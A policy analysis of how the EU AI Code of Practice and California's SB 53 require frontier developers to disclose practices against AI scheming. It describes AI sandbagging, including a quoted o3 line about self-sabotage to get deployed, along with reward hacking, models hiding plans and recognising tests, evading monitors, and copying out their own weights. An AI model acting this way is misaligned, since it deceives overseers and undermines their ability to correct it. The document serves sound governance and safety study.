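# Disclosure mandates and anti-scheming practice under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

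## Scheming, the practices meant to prevent it, and the two disclosure regimes

Disclosure mandates for frontier AI require developers of the most capable models to report how they assess and limit severe risks. The European Union has had such mandates since August 2025, under its AI Act, and California since January 2026, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Both cover the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve attention now. It would be more likely if a model deceived its developers, and researchers have proposed several ways of training and testing models to prevent such deception. Neither regime makes those methods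 compulsory in any detail. Developers must mostly describe what they do, and it is unclear whether this makes them behave more alike or changes their behavior at all.

### What counts as scheming

A model is scheming when it hides its aims or actions from its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so behavior must be both covert and misaligned to count. A coding agent that openly ignores its user's instruction is misaligned but not covert. A model that says it seems to be in a test has shown a skill that a schemer would need, but it has not hidden anything.

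In some tests of ability, researchers tell a model that a high score will lead to restrictions on its deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models score lower than usual in some of these experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action): "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" If a model deliberately gives wrong answers without disclosing it, the developer will misjudge what the model can do and may release it on that basis.

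A model that gets the same questions wrong because it cannot do them has made an honest error. One way to tell the difference is to change the stakes. Take out the sentence about restrictions, and a sandbagging model's score should recover while an incapable model's score stays roughly where it was. (Only roughly, since almost any change of wording can move a score a little.)

Reward hacking is a separate behavior, in which a model scores well through a shortcut without doing the task as intended, as when a coding model that has to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. The shortcut may be in plain view, and the model takes it only to score well on the task at hand, with no further goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes this from scheming and reserves the word "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, a narrower definition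 than the one above. For a goal-directed system somewhat better than humans, Carlsmith puts the chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer at about 25%. The distinction matters for testing because a reward-seeking model that is truthfully offered a reward for misbehaving has every reason to misbehave where the tester can see, while a schemer has reason to keep looking well behaved.

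In practice the categories overlap. In experiments, models have learned to hide their plans for reward hacking, and a model that cheats on a task and conceals it from its developers fits the broader definition of scheming even if it has no goals beyond that task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that current studies have not demonstrated persistent malign objectives in deployed frontier models, though models have concealed capabilities and resisted correction in staged tests.

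Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive but weak. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for posts in which users shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, used a language model to score them, and counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319. They instructed the model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which makes the count more credible. But 516 of the 698 incidents received five out of nine, the lowest qualifying score, and the total includes behaviour with only one of the two elements of scheming. The highest-scoring incident involved little concealment, since the agent published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had turned down its code. The researchers also compared the rise with growth in posts about the subject rather than growth in the use of AI agents.

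*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) relays a more basic objection to the whole line of research, which is that it may be repeating the mistakes of the ape-language studies of the 1970s by reading human-like strategy into behaviour without adequate theory or experimental controls. Many experiments also show what a model can do under pressure, when the relevant question is its propensity, meaning what it tends to do.

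### The practices whose uptake is in question

After teaching a model to predict text, developers set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, or reward, can reflect only what the grader sees, so work that merely looks honest earns as much as honest work. Carlsmith therefore expects careless human feedback to teach advanced models, by default, to seem better aligned with their developers' intentions than they are.

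Anti-scheming practice is a loose name for choices in training, testing and auditing meant to make scheming less likely or easier to detect. The main candidates are these:

- Keeping reward off the chain of thought. If developers grade only the answer or action, the model gains nothing by writing reasoning that looks good to a grader.
- Keeping reasoning readable. A model that has to work through a complicated plan in plain language gives people a chance to see the plan before it acts.
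- Not training against the detector that catches deception. A model under that kind of training can improve its score by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the detector misses, and the developer can no longer tell which has happened.
- Repairing training tasks that reward cheating. Every task on which a shortcut pays is practice in taking shortcuts, and perhaps in hiding them.
- Training directly on honesty, or on the reasons for good conduct. The hope is that a model will carry principles over to situations that no training task covered, where a list of forbidden acts would run out.
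- Auditing for hidden aims before release. A developer that finds a concealed goal at this stage can still retrain the model or hold it back.

The evidence for these practices is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when developers penalise behaviour that evades oversight, models may simply produce outputs that evade the monitoring, which is a reason for caution about grading the reasoning and training against detectors. It also describes an experiment relevant to faulty tasks, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but no more accurate.

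Readable reasoning has unusually broad support among the people who build these models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called it a "fragile opportunity". *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways it can fail: the chain of thought may omit information a monitor needs, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may make the wrong prediction even when the information is stated plainly. Omission is the most serious because even a better monitor can't recover what the model never wrote. The same paper finds that developers may be able to preserve useful reasoning by training for it explicitly. That is hard to reconcile with a flat rule of leaving the chain of thought alone, so two items on the list can conflict, depending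 on what the reward is for.

Honesty training has the problem Carlsmith describes. A schemer would also do well in it, since doing well is how it would avoid modification, so good results are little evidence of which kind of model the developer has. This is why there is interest in audits. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, and it lists designing tests that models cannot distinguish from real use as a research priority. Until auditors have such tests, a clean audit is weaker evidence against scheming than it appears.

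### The two regimes

The safety and security chapter is the relevant one of the three in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary to sign (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Whether or not a company signs, it must assess and mitigate "systemic risk" under Article 55 of the AI Act if its general-purpose model poses such a risk. The current threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that sign can show compliance by following the Code, and those that don't must show it by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2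 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require mitigations, and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover (European Commission). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the rules become enforceable in 2027 for models that were already on the market.

Compliance with SB 53 is mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report with each new model and a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit severe risks across their models. They must also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency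 Services (Cal OES). The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Disclosing a practice and having to follow it

Lawmakers could regulate training directly, for instance by forbidding developers to apply reward to the chain of thought. An inspector would then look for breaches in the training run. Under a duty to disclose, a developer that applies such reward complies if it reports this truthfully, and breaches the duty if it stays silent or reports falsely.

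SB 53 is fairly close to a pure disclosure law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers publish, and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirements that the legislature left out of the later bill, including a full shutdown capability, safety protocols before initial training, and annual independent audits. Even those requirements would not have determined how developers set rewards in training.

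SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. If a company's framework says that it never trains against its deception detector, the company is legally obliged to keep to that. A competitor whose framework doesn't address the practice has no such obligation. The provision therefore gives developers a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

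The Code is the more prescriptive of the two, so "disclosure regime" describes it a little loosely. Signatories must reduce risks to an acceptable level before release, although CSET points out that they define for themselves what is acceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples of safety mitigations. One is to filter out training data that might lead a model to write chains of thought that misrepresent its reasoning, but signatories may choose other measures.

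Lawmakers had a decent reason not to dictate training methods, because the science is still changing. A rule written in 2025 against any training pressure on the chain of thought might have outlawed the method that *Monitorability Is Trainable* found promising a year later. But this flexibility also lets a developer satisfy a reporting duty without changing how it trains its models. California's legislature seems to have recognized this. In the opening findings of SB 53, it states that the bill is intended to create more transparency and that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

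### Three ways of becoming alike

Convergence means developers becoming more alike in their documents, in what they measure or in how they train their models. Convergence in one of these areas is poor evidence of convergence in the others.

Documents are the easiest to check. One can compare several developers' safety frameworks and system cards (the public documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards) from before and after the duties began, to see whether they have come to cover the same risks in the same terms and at similar length. California's legislature explicitly wanted this consistency. It found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough and called for "standardized" reporting, though the Assembly's analysis found no particular standards in the bill. The comparison is harder in Europe because the Model Reports that signatories give the AI Office before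 release are mostly not public.

Two companies could each publish a section on loss of control and be writing about different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that some existing definitions of the term include failures that current systems already show, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Convergence in measurement would mean that companies published comparable results, from similar tests of the same behaviour under the same conditions, such as whether the testers could read the chain of thought and how often the model recognised the test. Even then, the shared measure might be a bad one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, which lets a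 developer present a more capable model as a safer one.

Convergence in training is the hardest kind to observe and bears most directly on scheming. It would mean that several developers had newly adopted the same practice, such as leaving the chain of thought out of the reward. A company's statement in a system card that it follows such a practice does not establish that it does. Confirmation would require records of the training runs or an outsider who had inspected them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rigorous verification of developers' safety claims requires deep, secure access to non-public information.

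Even if a change in training were confirmed, its cause would still be uncertain. Researchers at several of the largest developers co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues in July 2025, the same month the Code was published and before the duties of either regime applied. If those companies all protect the chain of thought today, shared research could explain it about as well as the law can. The evidence that the law caused the change would be stronger if the change came after the duties took effect and went further among companies under the rules than among those outside them. A developer's account that it altered a training run because of what it would otherwise have had to report would be stronger evidence still.

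## What the EU Code asks developers to report on deception, loss of control and training

Developers that sign the Code must give the AI Office much more detail about how they test a model than about how they train it. The safety and security chapter, which the European Commission publishes on its page for the Code, contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures, followed by a glossary and four appendices.

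*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, separates duties from suggestions fairly consistently. It states duties as things that "Signatories will" do and introduces suggestions with "e.g.", "such as" or "examples". Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so a developer that has to describe how it built a model, "including its training method and data", must cover both. It can ignore an item that follows "e.g." if it meets the duty some other way.

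The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. But the chapter's opening objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### The framework and the four compulsory risks

The process starts with the safety framework, which a developer must give final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. The framework sets out when during development the developer will run lighter tests, which levels of risk ("tiers") it uses to decide whether a model is acceptable, and what mitigations it would need at each tier. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.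 CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that these forecasts were a main topic at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum that the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs.

The developer then lists the risks its model poses and judges which ones are systemic. It has to assess four risks regardless: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore has to assess loss of control even if it finds it implausible. Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among its possible origins. The developer has to write scenarios for how it could happen, model them,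 and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a qualitative rating such as "moderate" is enough.

The Code's glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This explicitly includes behaviour that evades oversight in pursuit of a goal. The glossary's example is a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, so sandbagging is a form of deception. The definition is broader than scheming because it doesn't require the model's aims to differ from those its developers intended. A model that confidently tells every user the same falsehood might therefore count as deceptive. The definition may also be narrower in one respect, since a single well-hidden lie is arguably not systematic.

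Appendix 1.3 lists propensities that could give rise to a systemic risk, and several of them are close to scheming:

- misalignment with human intent
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
- harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking
- collusion with other AI models or systems

A separate list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and detecting when an evaluation is under way. Both lists help developers identify risks, but developers do not have to report on each item, so a signatory could probably comply without testing for collusion.

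### Tests that a model might see through

Developers must run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", with some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under Measure 3.2, these evaluations assess the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) "and/or" effects. The "and/or" appears to let a developer test thoroughly whether its model can evade oversight, but do much less to find out whether the model tends to do so.

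Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, and again gives sandbagging as the example. The methods it lists are mostly suggestions, such as giving the model more computing time or better tools, prompting it carefully, and fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples) in the hope of bringing out abilities it was holding back. At a minimum, developers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must reproduce the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. The second requirement is more relevant to scheming, since models can often tell tests from real use, but it doesn't oblige developers to show that the model was unaware of the test.

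Evaluations must also be reproducible and have internal and external validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting and a fair guide to behaviour outside it. For internal validity, the glossary suggests, among other things, using reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings", and measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight. For external validity, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world. Because all of these are optional, a developer whose model produces reasoning that evaluators can't read could instead point to large samples and repeated runs, which would do little to expose a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it.

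The people running the tests must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its chains of thought, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they searched early and found nobody suitable, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed or one that was on the market before the chapter appeared. If they found nobody suitable, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must score at most immaterially higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, present no materially different risk scenario, and have no known feature likely to raise the risk materially. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*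 describes a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent.

### Deciding whether to release

For each of the four compulsory risks, a developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must define them by capability and may add propensities. This suits scheming poorly, because two models can be equally able to deceive their developers but differ greatly in how often they do it, and tiers based on capability alone would not distinguish them. The drafters did have a reason to start from capability, because a model that can't evade oversight poses little danger from scheming whatever its aims, and a scheming model can hide its tendencies more easily than it can fake an ability it lacks.

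Developers may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for the model underperforming in tests and for mitigations failing or being subverted. Otherwise they must add mitigations and assess the model again, withholding or withdrawing it if necessary. They write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves but must justify them to the AI Office, which has begun to press them on how they use this freedom. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider taking more risk because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. At a Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

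The Code's glossary counts AI models among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies. Under the security rules, developers must guard against a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sabotaging training. The measures in Appendix 4.4 are sandboxes around models and checks of training data for tampering, but a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The security rules don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

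### The Model Report and its deadlines

A developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. It may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The developer can leave its account of how it trained the model for the full report.

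Signatories must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents developers from choosing flattering transcripts, but five samples are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model deceives its testers in 1% of runs, five random transcripts have about a 5% chance of including a case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 transcripts. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must also hand over any transcript that materially helps to explain a risk. The AI Office should therefore learn of deception that the developer noticed, but probably not of deception that went undetected in testing.

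A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's propensities or because a serious incident nearly happened. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It must send each update within five business days of approving it internally, with a log of what changed and why.

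Developers must also send the AI Office the framework and its updates, unredacted, within the same five-day limit. They must review the framework at least every 12 months and record any failures to follow it, but Measure 1.4 requires them to send in only the framework and its updates and doesn't mention the review.

Serious incidents have their own reporting timetable, which starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If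 developers catch a model deceiving them before any harm results, that would usually be a near miss, which can trigger a Model Report update but has no incident deadline.

### What developers must report about training

Five clauses reach into training, and they mix duties with examples.

| Clause | Duty | Example only |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1 | Put appropriate safety mitigations in place | Filter out training data that might lead to unfaithful chains of thought, which misrepresent the model's reasoning |
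| Measure 7.1(1) | Describe the training method and data at a high level, and how they differ from those of the developer's other released models | None |
| Measure 7.3(2)(c) | Describe the limitations of all safety mitigations | Training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify |
| Measure 7.3(4) | Describe at a high level the techniques planned for the next six months, how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and any new mitigations | None |
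| Measure 7.5(3) | Report information on material changes to the risk landscape | People find the model's chain of thought harder to read |

Measure 7.1 is the most direct of these, but a "high-level" description can omit a lot. A developer might only have to state that it used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on coding and mathematics tasks, and the measure does not require it to say whether the reward covered the chain of thought. The required comparison with earlier models is more useful. If a developer kept reward off the chain of thought in one model and applied it in the next, it has changed its training method, and there is a good argument that it must tell the AI Office. But a developer that has always rewarded the chain of thought has no change to report.

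The clause on limitations comes closest to addressing the worry about training against a detector. If a developer uses a monitor to find deceptive reasoning, trains the model not to produce it, and counts this training as a safety mitigation, it must describe the training's limitations. The Code's example is almost exactly this case. The clause leaves a gap, however, because the same pressure can arise as a side effect of training for better performance. A reward for tidy, confident-looking reasoning might teach a model to leave uncertainty or shortcuts out of its chain of thought, but the developer would have no reason to list that reward among its safety mitigations.

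Under Measure 7.5, developers must report whether and how the development of a model materially changes the risk landscape. A company that knows its training made a model's reasoning harder to read would therefore arguably have to explain the cause as well as the result. OpenAI, a signatory, has publicly disclosed something similar. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Because this disclosure was in a public system card, we can't tell from it whether Measure 7.5 had any influence.

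The six-month plan is unusual because it gives the AI Office some information before training happens. A developer that intends to use one of its models to develop another must say so in the plan, so the AI Office can ask about it early. The usefulness of this will depend on how specific the plans are. A recital to the chapter also states that information about future developments is subject to change, so a developer that describes one approach and then adopts another has not broken a promise.

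Measure 5.1 adds few requirements. Its eight examples of mitigations include filtering data, making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent, and defending against a model that can subvert other mitigations. A developer could use none of these and still comply, provided its mitigations are appropriate and robust enough.

The AI Office can ask for more information. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. It does not list the training method. The AI Office might still learn something about training from the record developers must keep of key decisions in assessing and mitigating risk, but only if a decision about training was part of that process.

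Martino Lena criticizes the Code more broadly for identifying the stages at which developers must disclose information but leaving them to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. This seems right about training but less fair to the rules on testing, which restrict a developer's choice considerably by requiring full results and random samples. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make value-laden choices. Developers would have to show where their own decisions fall on the list, but they would remain free to decide as they chose. An entry for what the reward covered would fill much of the gap in Measure 7.1.

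### What the public gets

The public receives far less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. It need not cover the training method or the six-month plan, and the measure sets no deadline. A developer need not publish a summary at all for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. (California's law, by contrast, makes publication the central duty.)

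Confidentiality makes convergence harder to measure, but it may also let companies be more candid with a regulator than they would be if competitors could read their reports. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies are more candid.

Independent researchers are another possible source of public information. Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires its developer to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its chains of thought where available, and to a version with the fewest safety mitigations. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. It must not retaliate against those who keep to certain conditions, and it can delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are also exempt from this measure. Evaluators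 with this access could show that a model's reasoning has become misleading, but they would have to infer how its training caused this.

### How competitors' practices set the standard

The glossary makes each signatory's duties depend partly on what its competitors do. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure may use either, or something more innovative, as long as it is suitable and necessary for managing the risk.

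The standard could rise without an amendment to the Code. If most signatories came to accept that developers should not apply reward to the chain of thought, as a safeguard, that would become best practice, and a signatory that did otherwise would find it harder to defend its mitigations as appropriate. It could still argue that its own method worked at least as well, and the recitals welcome alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But it would need a justification on file in case the AI Office asked for one.

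The Code sets a stricter standard for testing than for training. Frameworks, evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimates and the techniques for avoiding deception in tests must all be at least state of the art. Safety mitigations, which would include most training practices, need only be appropriate. A recital narrows this difference by stating that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Still, the Code will probably make signatories' testing for deception more alike before it has that effect on their training.

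The group that sets best practice is also small. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only about five to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a group that small, two or three companies could establish a practice or keep one from being accepted.

Confidentiality makes it harder for signatories to learn from one another. A signatory sees only what its competitors publish or choose to share, while the AI Office can compare all the Model Reports and issue guidance. Signatories can discuss how to apply the Code in the Taskforce. Shared templates may also help. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, has released an example framework that draws primarily on the Code and that any developer may copy. The AI Office may also look to other industries. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility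 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who within a company manages risk and compares them with best practices in other safety-critical industries.

So far the standard has not made biological risk evaluations easy to compare across providers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes the difficulty to differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Comparison is likely to be harder still for deception, because a model may be trying to defeat the test. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, which could have set common numerical measures, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. It also said that readers should not expect indicators in the final version.

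Best practice can also get worse. If competition led most signatories to start rewarding the chain of thought and accept this as the best available method, a developer that did the same could call it best practice. The definition of "state of the art" offers some protection because it refers to research, and independent scientists can keep showing that a widely accepted method is unsafe. This protection is weaker for training practices, because they are covered through the recital on appropriate measures and not by an explicit duty.

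## What California's SB 53 asks developers to report

SB 53 is much shorter than the Code and leaves more to the developer. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), sets no standards for tests, lists no propensities, and does not require developers to explain how they trained their models. But it makes developers publish more than the Code does. It also requires them to file an incident report when a model deceives them and no one has yet been hurt, a case for which the Code sets no incident deadline.

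### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the Act's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

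- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that evades control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if harm on this scale could foreseeably follow. The Code, by contrast, requires signatories to assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, whether or not they expect casualties. The words "single incident" narrow California's definition further. If a model weakened its developer's monitoring slightly every week for a year, and no step did harm by itself, the Act would cover the risk only if the steps could lead to a single incident on that scale.

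The Act also excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists several of these exemptions among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

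### The published framework

Large developers, meaning those above the Act's revenue threshold, must publish a framework that describes how they "approach" ten matters. Most concern process: which standards and industry best practices the developer draws on, how it uses outside assessors, secures the weights of unreleased models, responds to incidents it identifies and how it identifies them, how it governs itself, and when it updates the framework. Others concern decisions about a model, including the developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews these thresholds and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

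The remaining item comes closest to scheming and covers catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models, including risk from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Internal use is a sensible place to look for this because a model may have access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the training of the next model, well before customers can use it. The Act has no equivalent clause for released models, so a developer would address circumvention there only through its general thresholds and mitigations.

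It is unclear how much a developer has to write. A framework could describe an approach by explaining that an automated monitor reads every internal agent's actions and a person reviews whatever it flags, or by stating that current models are too weak to get around oversight and that the developer will revisit the matter next year. The thresholds have the same weakness as the Code's tiers, because they concern what a model can do, and the Act does not require any for what it tends to do.

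A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A company that had promised never to train against its deception detector could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and explain why. Under the Code, it would have to tell only the AI Office, unless it judged publication necessary.

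*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind this arrangement. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The Act provides much less for verification than for self-management and disclosure. Cal OES receives reports but has no express power to inspect a model or demand training records.

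### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

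A system card that contains this information is enough. The Act encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but does not require it, whereas the Code includes best practice in its definition of an appropriate measure. The Act also does not require developers to attach transcripts, explain how they scored a test, or disclose whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

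A developer has to report on its training methods only if its framework covers them. If the framework commits the developer to keeping reward off the chain of thought, for example, then doing so is a step taken to fulfil the framework, and the report should summarise it. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the details of a reward could plausibly be a trade secret. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

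A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, but giving it to an outside tester mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

### Summaries for Cal OES

The Act partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send Cal OES a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version exempts the summaries from the state's public records law and directs Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

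The phrase "any assessment" doesn't specify how often a developer must assess internal use, what the assessment must cover, or how long the summary should be. A developer that assessed its internal models briefly once a year would have much less to summarise than one that assessed them thoroughly every month. The developer's framework limits this freedom only as far as the commitments the developer has made in it.

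### False statements and employees who report them

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. The ban isn't confined to the documents that the Act requires, so it could cover a blog post or a company's testimony to a legislature. It does exempt statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. (The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so for the others the ban has less behind it.)

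A sentence such as "we do not apply reward to the chain of thought" probably falls under the ban if the company presents the practice as a safeguard against loss of control. The sentence might not fall under the ban if the company mentions the practice only as a technical detail. The company could avoid the legal risk by leaving the sentence out.

Outsiders can rarely check such a statement, so checking it depends largely on employees. The Act forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly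 updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

In court, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the reward code may not be covered, despite being perhaps the most likely person to notice a fault in it. That engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of the Act, but would not have the Act's protection for reporting a danger that doesn't violate any rule. Lawmakers removed protection for contractors when they narrowed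 the bill.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty covers unreleased models as well. There are four kinds of incident:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Theft alone is not enough.
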